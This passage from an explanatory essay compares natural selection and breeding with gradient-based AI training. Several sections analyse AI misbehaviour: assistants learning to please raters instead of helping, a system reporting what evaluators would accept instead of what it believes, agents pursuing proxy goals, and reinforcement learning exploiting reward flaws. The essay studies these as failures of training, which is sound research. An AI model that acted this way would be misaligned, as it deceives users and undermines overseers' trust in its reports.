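William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, tried choosing whole cages instead. He housed hens from the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a group. In his 1996 results, the annual death rate in the selected line's shared cages fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the fourth, about the same as for unselected hens housed alone. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year. Such a steep fall in deaths over two generations is surprising, and differences between years may account for some of it. Because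 relatives were housed together, the method favoured restraint towards kin, and hens that were kind to strangers may have had no special advantage.

Breeders who selected individual hens had an outer gap, because they wanted productive cages but their signal favoured productive hens. Muir improved matters by changing what he measured. More feedback on individual hens would not have helped. A breeder who counted each hen's eggs every hour and responded to every count would have bred for aggression more efficiently.

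### A model of selection among copies

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, analyse a mathematical model of AI agents in which it also matters whether one looks at the individual or the group. In each generation, many copies of an agent face the same situation. Each copy either completes its assigned task or obeys a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. The environment then rewards one of these actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves a fixed number of copies in the next generation, and the rest leave none.

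Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations and good conduct in the other 20 percent. A single copy does best by always doing the task. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards good conduct, which takes five generations on average.

Now let a share *f* of the copies do the task, and let each successful copy leave *m* copies. The lineage grows by a factor of *m* × *f* when the environment rewards the task, and by *m* × (1 − *f*) when it rewards conduct. The average logarithm of this factor gives the long-run growth rate:

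growth rate = ln *m* + 0.8 ln *f* + 0.2 ln(1 − *f*)

This is highest where 0.8/*f* = 0.2/(1 − *f*), so *f* = 0.8. The best division of copies matches how often the environment rewards each action. A copy in this lineage succeeds only 68 percent of the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. With *m* = 2, other divisions compare as follows.

| Share of copies doing the task | Chance that a copy succeeds | Long-run growth of the lineage per generation |
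|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | +21% |
| 95% | 77% | +5% |
| 99% | 79% | −21% |
| 100% | 80% | Extinction, after five generations on average |

The lineage does worse as individual copies succeed more often. This depends heavily on the copies all getting the same outcome. If each copy faced a separate draw, losses would average out within every generation, and always doing the task would be best. If all copies get the same outcome in half of the generations, the best share of copies doing the task is 0.88.

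Brennan and colleagues compare three ways of building the agent. The first always does the task. In a sandbox, a test environment that rewards only task completion, selection favours this behaviour over every other, whatever objectives the developers built in. The second gives fixed weights to the task and to the rule. It becomes more likely to break the rule as the task becomes more valuable, even in situations where humans never reward breaking it. The third counts which actions the environment has rewarded in each situation, and with enough experience its behaviour converges on the frequencies that the environment rewards. Brennan and colleagues call this socialisation when humans supply the rewards.

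Later training can undo socialisation. Suppose an agent chooses between following a rule and breaking it to do a task, in proportion to a count of rewards for each that starts at one. If humans then reward following the rule 100 times and never reward breaking it, the agent's chance of breaking the rule is 1/102, or about 1 percent. If it then goes into a sandbox that rewards the task 100 times, that chance rises to 50 percent. If humans had rewarded following the rule 1,000 times, it would take 1,000 sandbox rewards to reach 50 percent. But in the first case, 10 sandbox rewards are enough to raise the chance to about 10 percent, so violations can become common long before the agent's usual behaviour changes. An agent with limited memory is even more vulnerable.

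Brennan and colleagues conclude that learned conduct follows what the environment rewards, which may not be what people ought to value. A badly designed environment socialises an agent as effectively as a good one. The hens are a specific case of this, and the general finding supports the view that choosing the signal is most of the work. Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks, and the results suggest that both the training target and the retention of experience matter. They do not claim to have shown that deployed language models work the same way.

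The 80/20 result shouldn't be read as a prediction about ordinary training. Developers who train one network to maximise its average reward are not culling a population that shares a single fate, and their training would push the network towards doing the task every time. The model also describes only behaviour. Its equations don't distinguish a copy that obeys a rule because it cares about the rule from one that obeys because obedience has been rewarded, so we can learn a good deal from the model about outer gaps but almost nothing about inner ones.

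### Reward circuits and the learning brain

Selective breeding adds a human chooser to natural selection but keeps its sparse feedback. Learning within a lifetime has dense feedback and no chooser, and several writers think it is the closest biological counterpart to AI training. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, argues this in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence). In his preferred comparison, the genome corresponds to the code that engineers write for training and running a system. Learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, an adult's thoughts and actions correspond to the trained system, and evolution corresponds only to the engineers themselves.

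Byrnes's reason is that automated search works well for designing things that are extremely complicated but take little computation to run, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm, by contrast, often takes weeks to run on a large cluster of computers, and it rests on fairly simple principles that people can work out. He therefore expects people to keep designing learning algorithms by hand and to use those algorithms to find the complicated programs. For an analogy with evolution to hold, an automated search would have to invent the learning algorithm too.

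Byrnes's claim is about how engineers will build AI. He says he has no idea whether his scenario makes safe AI easier or harder to achieve than the evolutionary one, and he expects very difficult inner alignment problems in both.

An essay in the magazine Asterisk explains Byrnes's account of how the brain gets its feedback. He divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the neocortex and hippocampus, starts out knowing little and builds up a model of the world. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the signals that train the rest of the brain. It rewards things that usually lead to survival and reproduction, such as food, warmth, play, exploration and company, because an animal that learned only from survival and reproduction themselves would learn too late. The steering subsystem also processes sensory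 input itself. Its superior colliculus picks out faces and threats before the cortex has learned what a face is.

A scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires will feel ashamed, even though her brainstem has no concept of a colleague. As the previous section explained, such a concept has no fixed location in the brain that genes could specify. To explain how learned ideas can still trigger reactions like shame, Byrnes proposes that the brain contains circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. An assessor for laughter begins with inputs from many neurons in the learning subsystem. Connections that help it predict laughter survive and the others weaken. Tickling, a mild threat in a safe setting, makes a baby laugh. Years later the same assessor responds to a joke, because the learning subsystem now represents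 the joke as another harmless surprise.

If Byrnes is right, genes can attach motives to concepts they could not have specified, which would make natural selection's indirect control less of a handicap than it first appears. But an assessor needs an innate reaction that it can learn to predict. The brainstem reacts to tickling and to a crying infant, but not to an increase in inclusive fitness.

The evidence for this is suggestive. In songbirds, dopamine neurons fire according to how closely a sung note matches the song the bird learned from its tutor, and this response weakens when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each serving a different compartment of the brain region that learns associations. In mice, a disproportionate number of the brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution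 had specified the steering circuits in the most detail. According to the Asterisk essay, researchers are still far from confirming the details.

Lifetime learning seems to resemble AI training more than natural selection does, since both change the network that will later act. The resemblance is weaker for language models than for the systems Byrnes has in mind, which would keep learning while in use. Asterisk notes that developers do not train language models the way he describes and that a model's knowledge is fixed once training ends. Byrnes doubts that language models will lead to general intelligence.

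Dense feedback has had mixed results in humans. People generally want things that their reward circuits respond to, which suggests that frequent feedback can tie a learner fairly closely to its signal, but they don't reliably want what those circuits evolved to promote. A thought experiment from this debate replaces natural selection with a designer on the savannah 100,000 years ago who wants people to have many descendants. She can write their reward circuits once and can't change them afterward. It would be sensible for her to reward sweet food and exploration. Her people later satisfy their taste for exploring by playing video games indoors, and take drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. Some also care intensely about tattoos or the position of Jupiter, and it is hard to see which of her rewards led to those interests.

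### The best reward for a limited learner

One might think that the designer's mistake was to reward anything other than descendants. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used computer simulations to show why this is wrong for a learner with limited time and ability. They separated the *fitness function*, by which an outside observer judges an agent's whole life, from the *reward function*, from which the agent learns. They then defined the best reward as

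*R*\* = the reward function *R* that maximises E[*F*(*h*)]

Here *h* is the history of an agent that learns from *R* in an environment like those it may face, *F* is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over environments and chance. This definition does not require *R*\* to equal *F*.

Singh, Lewis and Barto simulated an agent in a small grid with two boxes that could hold food. The agent's fitness depended on how much it ate, and they searched many reward functions for the one that led to the highest fitness. In one version, food became available only halfway through the agent's life. The best reward function for this version rewarded eating and gave a smaller reward for opening boxes. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes before there was anything to eat, so they were ready when food arrived. Agents rewarded only for eating had nothing to learn from until then. In another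 simulation, fitness depended only on avoiding hunger, but an agent could not eat while it was thirsty. The best reward function also rewarded relief from thirst, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness.

Valuing proxies makes up for the limits of an agent that has to learn by trial and error, though it would not help an agent that could work out every consequence in advance. On this account, a competent designer would build in a desire for proxies, and the squirrel's urge to hoard looks less like a failure of selection. Developers do something similar when they add rewards for intermediate steps.

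But an agent that gets an extra reward for opening boxes will keep opening them in a world where all the boxes are empty, for as long as the reward continues. Selection may take many generations to remove such a reward, whereas a developer who notices the problem can change the reward and retrain the agent.

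## What per-token gradients settle and what they leave open

Pretraining corrects a language model on every token of text before the model receives any reward, and post-training on example answers corrects it in the same way. Optimists about AI training rely heavily on the density of these corrections. The mathematics is simple enough to show how far this density can determine a model's goals.

### One update

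The loss on a piece of text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, calculated as in the "Paris" example:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens)

Suppose the text contains "After the flood the bridge is closed", and the network gives "bridge" a probability of 1 percent and "is" and "closed" 50 percent each. These three tokens add 4.61, 0.69 and 0.69 to the loss, an average of about 2.

One update then runs as follows.

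1. At every position in the text, the network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. It converts the scores into probabilities.
2. For each of these scores, the derivative of the loss is the token's probability, minus 1 if that token was the right one. At the last position this gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for "closed". If "open" had a probability of 20 percent, its derivative is 0.2. Reducing the loss therefore means raising the score of "closed" and lowering every other score in proportion to its probability.
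3. Backpropagation works backwards from these derivatives. It computes how much each number in the network's last layer affected the scores, then does the same for the layer before, and continues until it has a derivative for every parameter.
4. Gradient descent adds up the derivatives from all positions and adjusts the parameters accordingly.

Natural selection has no counterpart to the third step. Backpropagation takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as running the network forward on the text, and it yields all the derivatives at once. Finding them by trial and error would mean changing one parameter slightly, rerunning the text, and measuring the change in the loss, 405 billion times for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

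### Searching by mutation

Trial and error takes less compute if it changes all the parameters at once, at random, and keeps the result if it is better. This looks like natural selection, and some writers say it amounts to gradient descent when the changes are small.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a version of this claim. Their procedure adds a random number with standard deviation σ to every parameter of a single network. It accepts the mutation if the loss falls. If the loss rises by Δ*L*, it accepts with probability e^(−βΔ*L*), where β sets how strict the test is. Small mutations are as likely to raise the loss as to lower it, but the procedure rejects some of those that raise it, and rejects more of them where the slope is steep. The parameters therefore drift downhill. As σ approaches zero, the average change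 per step becomes

−(βσ²/2) × ∂*L*/∂*w*

which is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2. Individual runs also wander randomly around this path. The correspondence is exact only for vanishingly small mutations, though Whitelam and colleagues also observed it in simulations with larger ones.

Extending the result to natural selection takes more assumptions. Fitness must not change over time, a genome must be a fixed list of continuous numbers, and mutations must be tiny and equally likely in every direction. The population must also either avoid recombination or mix its genes completely. Defenders of the extension accept that no real population fully meets these conditions, but they think the model captures enough of selection to justify the comparison.

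Critics object that the randomness in ordinary training differs from that of mutation because it comes from which texts happen to be in a batch. If two parameters both help with French verbs, a batch with a lot of French will move them together, whereas random mutations are as likely to move them apart. Critics also point out that almost any method that compares nearby points will go downhill when its steps are small enough, because only the slope distinguishes one direction from another. Showing that selection does this too establishes very little about what it has in common with gradient descent.

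"Equivalent" does seem too strong. The argument from evolution depends only on the weaker claim that both processes keep whatever improves a measured result, which neither side disputes. The proof also doesn't address selection's indirect control, since selection changes genomes, while this procedure directly changes the network that performs the task.

Recent work makes it possible to put a number on the difference in precision. Evolution strategies are methods that create many random mutants of a network, score each one, and move the network towards an average of the mutants weighted by score. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, split each such move into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it, which is noise. In a simple model where the slope is constant,

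noise ÷ signal ≈ √((*d* − 1)/*N*)

where *d* is the number of parameters and *N* the number of mutants. With 7 billion parameters and 30 mutants, the noise is about 15,000 times the signal. Making them equal would take about 7 billion mutants per step.

Surprisingly, 30 mutants can be enough. Dailey and colleagues trained a language model of about this size on small Sudoku puzzles, and for much of the run every mutant did worse than the network it came from, yet that network kept improving. In so many dimensions, all the mutants lie at almost the same distance from the original and are damaged about equally, so the differences between their scores still show which directions are better. Averaging then cancels part of the noise. The model improved more slowly when the researchers instead took a small step towards the best mutant alone.

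Pretraining appears to need many more mutants. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 mutants per step. The model reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of test text, compared with 3.58 for a model trained by backpropagation. This shows that a search using only overall scores can train a model to predict text if it makes enough attempts. It doesn't show that mutation is the better method, because the two models had different architectures.

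The main advantages of backpropagation are therefore efficiency and precision. It should help a network match its targets closely, which narrows the inner gap in the situations that training covers. But a mutation search with the same loss would be optimizing for the same targets, and if those targets are wrong, backpropagation will fit the network to them sooner.

### Bits about the text

An average loss of 2 per token, computed with natural logarithms, is 2 / ln 2 ≈ 2.9 bits. A page of 1,000 tokens therefore comes to about 2,900 bits, whereas even a generous estimate of what natural selection can add to a genome is 600 bits per generation.

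These numbers aren't a sound basis for comparison. The 2.9 bits measure how unpredictable the text was to the network, which may learn less than that from it. If the text lists the results of fair coin tosses, for example, the loss stays at 1 bit per toss however long training goes on, because the network never gets better at guessing the next result. Most of what the network does learn is about things in the text, such as floods, grammar and which bridges are likely to close.

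To find out how much a token reveals about a goal, we have to compare two goals. If a system with goal A would give the token a probability of *p*_A and a system with goal B a probability of *p*_B, then the token's evidence for A over B is

log₂(*p*_A / *p*_B) bits

Suppose a user asks whether the bridge is open, and the target answer is "closed". If the user has no preference, a system that wants to help and a system that wants to please might both give "closed" a probability of 50 percent. The token then has a loss of 1 bit but provides log₂ 1 = 0 bits of evidence about which goal the system has. If the user badly wants to cross, the pleasing system might give "closed" only 5 percent while the helping system stays at 50, so the same token provides log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits in favour of helping. A few dozen tokens of this second kind could distinguish these two systems, which even a trillion of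 the first kind could not do.

### Two goals, one gradient

The case in which the evidence is zero on every token sets a strict limit on what density can do. Let *y*_A(*x*) be the output that goal A favours on input *x*, and *y*_B(*x*) the output that goal B favours. Suppose the two are the same for every input in training. A developer who wants A and uses *y*_A as the targets is minimising

*L*_A(*w*) = −Σ log *p*_w(*y*_A(*x*) | *x*)

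where *w* stands for all the parameters. Replacing *y*_A with *y*_B changes no term in this sum, so *L*_A(*w*) = *L*_B(*w*) for every possible setting of the parameters. Two functions that are equal everywhere have equal derivatives, and so

∂*L*_A/∂*w* = ∂*L*_B/∂*w*

If the developer who wants A and the developer who wants B start with the same network and use the same data in the same order, their networks will be identical after every update. In any situation where A and B require different behavior, the system will therefore fail to do what at least one of them wanted.

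This argument doesn't depend on the number of tokens. Scoring every token instead of every document adds terms to the sum, but the terms still match. The argument also applies to rewards, provided that the developers would give each thing the system does in training the same reward under either goal.

The proof concerns two intentions behind one set of data, so it needs care when applied to two networks. A network whose goal is to help and one whose goal is to please have different parameters, so the same text can change them in different ways. But they have the same score, and if both match the targets as well as possible, the gradient is zero for both and training has no tendency to turn one into the other.

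Dense feedback rules out many solutions. If a network assigns the right token a probability of 1 percent where a better one would assign 50 percent, its loss on that token is 3.9 nats higher, and gradient descent can trace the error to the parameters responsible. Simplicia, the optimist in *The Standard Analogy*, is right that this "tightly constrains the solutions". But the constraint applies to behaviour on inputs like those in training, so a goal that differs from the intended one only on other inputs adds no loss.

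### When raters prefer the wrong answer

Perfect ties are probably rare in large datasets, since some example will eventually separate any two goals. More data will bring out the right goal only if those examples favor it.

Suppose an assistant could learn either to help the user or to please the rater. In 99.9 percent of cases, one answer does both, and raters approve of it. In the remaining 0.1 percent, the helpful answer and the pleasing answer differ, and raters favour the pleasing one 60 percent of the time. An assistant that always pleases the rater would win approval in 99.96 percent of cases, compared with 99.94 percent for one that always helps the user.

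| Training examples | Examples where the goals disagree | Expected split, pleasing to helping | Chance that most of them favour helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 6 to 4 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 60 to 40 | 2% |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 6,000 to 4,000 | Practically zero |

Suppose one example in a thousand distinguishes pleasing the rater from helping, and raters favour pleasing in 60 percent of those cases. A set of 10,000 examples then has about 10 that distinguish the goals. With 10, helping comes out ahead by luck 17 percent of the time and ties 20 percent of the time. A set of 10 million has about 10,000, enough that luck no longer matters. Now suppose a learner starts out thinking "raters favour pleasing 60 to 40" and "raters favour helping 60 to 40" are equally likely. Each distinguishing example multiplies the odds of the hypothesis it supports by 1.5. A split of 6 to 4 gives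 odds of 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, for pleasing, and a split of 6,000 to 4,000 gives 1.5²⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁵² to 1.

A model trained on the preferred answers with the per-token loss would behave a little differently, because that loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If *q* is the model's probability of giving the pleasing answer in a disputed case, the average loss is −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *q* = 0.6. The model would give the pleasing answer in 60 percent of these cases and the helpful one in the rest. The developers wanted no pleasing answers in these cases, but more data would bring the model closer to 60 percent.

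The problem here is an outer gap, which is easy to miss because a developer who checked 1,000 ratings at random would expect to find only one case where the goals disagree. Improving how people judge the 10,000 disputed cases would do more good than collecting another 10 million examples, but someone would have to find those cases first.

### Which goal agents learn when two fit

An early experiment on separating examples used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

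The reward was correct throughout, so there was no outer gap. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training, and the agents learned something closer to going right. They might instead have learned to reach the tall wall at the end of the level, but further tests by Langosco and colleagues favoured going right. Still, the agents didn't ignore the coin altogether, since they missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

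When the coin was placed randomly in 2 percent of training levels, the agents became much more likely to go after it wherever it was, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level could also find coins in the rest of it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned to pursue the coin when it kept learning on levels with moved coins, even though it received no reward there. That agent had an advantage over the original ones, which saw no moved coins before the test.

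A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues was less encouraging. They trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner, and the agents later went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, so that going to the corner no longer always worked. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

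*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why a few separating examples may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner succeeds in the other 99 percent, so it passes if training stops once performance is within 1 percent of the best possible. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90 percent of mazes after release, the same mouse succeeds in only 10 percent. The paper's first theorem generalises this example by showing that some policy that pursues the proxy counts as good enough whenever the share of separating examples is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to find such a policy.

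The proposed remedy is to choose training levels by regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the agent's return. The corner-seeking mouse has no regret in most mazes and a lot in the few where the cheese has moved. An adversary seeking high regret will therefore keep presenting those mazes until the mouse learns to follow the cheese. A second theorem shows that an agent whose worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest achievable will also be within that margin of the best return on any mixture of levels. In practice, the adversaries are imperfect. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than training on a fixed random mixture but still produced some agents with the wrong goal.

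This seems the right way to use dense feedback, because it concentrates the feedback on cases where it can distinguish between goals. But the reward must be reliable in those cases, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. With the raters described above, the method would backfire. An assistant that always helps wins approval in 40 percent of disputed cases when it could have won 60 percent, so the adversary would fill training with disputed cases and teach the assistant to please the raters.

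All of these agents were small networks playing games. They show that a correct reward can leave an agent's goal undetermined, and that a few well-chosen examples can largely determine it. We can't infer from them how often training leaves a large language model's goal undetermined.

### What breaks a tie

When the data don't decide between goals, the outcome depends on the network and on what it learned earlier. A model with two parameters is enough to show how. Suppose it scores an answer as

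score = *a* × *h* + *b* × *p*

where *h* is 1 if the answer is helpful and *p* is 1 if it is pleasing, and both are otherwise 0. Training moves the score of good answers towards 1. Every good answer in training is both helpful and pleasing, so its score is *a* + *b*, and any two values that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. The derivatives for *a* and *b* are equal, so each update changes both by the same amount.

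If both parameters start at 0, training ends with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.5. If earlier training has raised *b* to 0.8, it ends with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9. Both models fit the training data equally well, but the first scores a helpful but unwelcome answer at 0.5 and the second scores it at 0.1. Order matters because whatever is learned first reduces the error, which leaves less error to train anything else.

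Ease of detection has a similar effect. Suppose both parameters start at 0 but the signal for a pleasing answer is three times as strong, so that *p* is 3 instead of 1. The derivative for *b* is then three times as large, and training ends with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3. Pleasing accounts for 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the score because its signal was stronger, even though nothing in the targets favoured it.

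The same small model shows why separating examples are valuable. If we add a helpful, unwelcome answer with a target of 1 to the training data for the version that ended with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9, the error on that answer is 0.9, and its gradient changes only *a*. With enough such examples, training will raise *a* to 1 and lower *b* to 0. A real network can fit the new examples in many more ways, including by learning them as exceptions.

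Langosco and colleagues saw a similar preference in another maze. They trained agents to reach a yellow line, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Colour and shape had both identified the target in training, but the agents mostly followed colour. The researchers expect agents to learn proxies that use simpler features than the intended goal or that occur more often than it does.

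This preference for simplicity gives optimists hope. Simplicia argues that neural networks generalise at all because most settings of their parameters compute fairly simple functions, so training roughly amounts to picking a random network that fits the data. The simplest function that predicts web text is probably just a predictor of web text, since a schemer that predicts text as a means to some other end would be more complicated. Her opponent, Doomimir, similarly concedes that the shortest program that does modular addition correctly for all inputs up to a googol would probably work on larger inputs too, although countless other programs match it up to a googol and fail beyond.

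Simplicia's argument is fairly persuasive for pretraining. It is harder to apply to an assistant, because it isn't obvious whether "give accurate advice" or "give advice that raters will think accurate" is simpler for a network trained on a great deal of text about both advice and people. A preference for simplicity helps the developers only if the goal they intended is the simpler of the two.

### What feedback on behaviour can't guarantee

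Theorists met a version of this problem long before language models. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour, which is often impossible because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. An agent that always runs to the end of the level might value the coin, the wall or the running. Langosco and colleagues note that a similar ambiguity arises in ordinary reinforcement learning when several features predict the reward equally well. The reward then doesn't determine which goal the agent learns.

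Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a result of this kind about honesty. Their example is a system that uses reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed to answer questions about the weather. Its developers can check its answers about these measurements, but they can't directly check an answer about sunshine, which nobody measured. Their feedback therefore can't depend on whether the sun was shining.

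An honest system reports its own best estimate, while a different system might report whatever its evaluators would judge to be true. As long as the evaluators are right about everything they check, both systems give the same answers and get the same feedback. Suppose the wind gauge jams and shows no wind, but both systems can infer from the other measurements that a gale is blowing. The honest system reports a gale, and the other reports calm because evaluators who trust the gauge would mark that as correct.

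Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy using feedback that depends only on behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. More careful raters would fix the rater example, where the feedback was often wrong, but they couldn't remove this ambiguity.

Because of the words "with certainty", the theorem doesn't imply that dishonest systems are likely, and a tie-breaker such as simplicity might favour an honest system almost every time. The theorem also applies only to strategies that don't distinguish between equally capable systems, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine how a network arrives at its answers. But it does mean that an argument for expecting honesty has to be based on something about the network or the learning process, not just the amount or quality of the feedback.

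### Whether a wide channel is worse

Yudkowsky and Soares think fine-grained feedback may be harmful, not just insufficient, because a process that can store more detail has less need to find a goal that covers every case. In their view, the genome's small size favoured real honesty, while a network can store enough separate patterns to seem honest without being honest.

Their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that timing mattered, because our ancestors had to look honest in many situations before they were clever enough to work out when a lie was safe. They explain friendship similarly, saying that genes that produced real friends were a "simple hack" for producing organisms that looked like good friends. Gradient descent also favors simple solutions, but less strongly. A network can learn to predict what a friendly person will say without becoming friendly, just as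 it can predict a drunk person's words without becoming drunk.

Yudkowsky and Soares support this with a guess about how language models work. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each performing about four operations in sequence, so the model can take at most about 500 sequential steps to produce a token. They suspect that such a model is largely an enormous collection of shallow, heavily overlapping patterns. They call this a "wild guess" and apply it to the models of 2024. They grant that a model can reason for longer by writing out intermediate steps, and that the models of 2025 seemed less shallow.

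The natural reply is that a process that can add patterns one by one can also remove them one by one. A dog breeder who wants to stop dogs from biting strangers has to wait for suitable puppies and may lose other good traits. A developer can train a model in the situations where it misbehaves, and gradient descent will adjust the parameters that contributed to the behaviour.

Suppose a model could lie in 1,000 kinds of situation and training covers 990 of them. Fine-grained updates should remove the lying from those 990 far more quickly than breeding could. These repairs will carry over to the other 10 if a single mechanism produces the model's honesty everywhere, but not if the model has a separate pattern for each kind of situation. The two sides can agree about the 990, so their disagreement is about whether gradient descent tends to build one mechanism or many.

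Some evidence favours shared mechanisms. After training with coins in only the last part of the level, CoinRun agents pursued coins everywhere, which separate patterns for each coin position wouldn't explain. Simplicia cites a network trained on modular arithmetic, in which researchers found an algorithm for addition rather than a memorised table. But these were small networks trained on narrow tasks, and a network with hundreds of billions of parameters has much more room for exceptions.

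An experiment with language models gives weak evidence for the opposite view. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning tended to exploit flaws in the reward unless developers added a penalty, while a mutation search with only 30 mutants kept the model's behaviour reasonable. Perhaps a cruder search is less able to learn a subtle trick. But both methods can work from one score per response, so the comparison is little evidence about feedback on every token. The two methods also differ in how they explore.

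The biological half of the argument is weaker than it looks. A narrow channel also gave squirrels a crude urge to hoard, the sort of proxy that optimists blame on the narrowness. The supplement itself notes that male lions kill other males' cubs, so the channel didn't reliably produce friendship either. Compact solutions can be good or bad, and developers who want a model to keep a patient's secrets but report a crime may need a wider channel to convey the exceptions.

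Still, the reply works only for faults that show up in training, because gradient descent doesn't weaken a pattern until an example elicits it and the training signal penalizes it. In the rater example's disputed cases, the signal penalizes helpfulness more often than not, so fine-grained updates would remove helpfulness from those cases as efficiently as they remove anything else.

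## Rewards given for whole tasks and rewards given for steps

Language models get token-by-token feedback for only part of their training. Much of post-training now uses reinforcement learning, which means training on rewards, and the rewards often arrive late. A model that repairs a program or solves a maths problem may write thousands of tokens before a grader runs the tests or checks the answer and returns a single score. Reinforcement learning therefore partly resembles natural selection, which also gives one result for a long stretch of behaviour.

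### How one score changes thousands of tokens

A target token gives gradient descent something to differentiate, namely the probability that the network assigned to it. A test result does not, because the program simply passes or fails. Policy gradient methods get around this by differentiating the probability that the model writes a given answer. The average reward is

*J*(*w*) = Σ *p*_w(*y*) × *R*(*y*)

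where the sum runs over all possible answers *y*, *p*_w(*y*) is the probability that a network with parameters *w* writes the answer, and *R*(*y*) is its reward. The derivative of *p* equals *p* times the derivative of log *p*, so

∂*J*/∂*w* = average of *R*(*y*) × ∂ log *p*_w(*y*)/∂*w*

over answers that the model itself writes. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so one attempt changes the parameters like this:

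new *w* = *w* + η × (*R* − *b*) × Σ ∂ log *p*_w(token | earlier tokens)/∂*w*

Here *b* is a baseline, often the average reward over several attempts at the same problem. Subtracting it makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

Suppose a model attempts a problem ten times and succeeds once, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The baseline is 0.1. Every token of the successful attempt gets a weight of 0.9, even those in a wrong turn that the model later corrected, and every token of the other nine attempts gets −0.1, even those in sound steps. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard method for language models, works this way. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) notes that GRPO gives every token equal credit, whatever the token contributed.

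Averaging over many attempts partly corrects this. If all ten attempts begin with the word "Okay", its weights add up to 0.9 − 9 × 0.1 = 0, so the model becomes neither more nor less likely to use it. A useful step becomes more likely because it appears more often in successful attempts, but the difference can take a long time to show. Suppose half of all attempts begin by listing the possible cases, and these succeed 12 percent of the time while the others succeed 8 percent of the time. Listing cases then has an average weight of +0.02, but the standard deviation for a single attempt is about 0.3. It takes roughly 1,000 attempts that list cases before the average is two standard errors above zero. Meanwhile, training also strengthens habits that appeared in successful attempts by luck.

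### Bits per attempt

A pass-or-fail result is most informative when it is hard to predict. If a model passes with probability *p*, the average information in one result is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

| Pass rate | Bits from a pass | Bits from a failure | Average bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
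| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Pass-or-fail feedback on a whole task provides at most one bit of information per attempt on average. At a pass rate of 10 percent, the feedback on a 5,000-token attempt averages less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a report by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab on cheaper ways to train models, used this reasoning to predict that reinforcement learning would need to change very little in a network. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplies at most about 320,000 bits. Training an add-on with about 3 million parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's own. Small add-ons did worse than full training when the researchers used large sets of example answers. Both results fit the estimate, although they measure how many parameters the changes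 need and don't count the bits.

According to the same report, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made 5.3 million attempts during training. At one bit per attempt, that is about 0.7 megabytes. At its upper limit of 600 bits per generation, natural selection could add as much to a genome in about 9,000 generations. Both figures are upper limits, but they are much closer to each other than to the volume of pretraining text.

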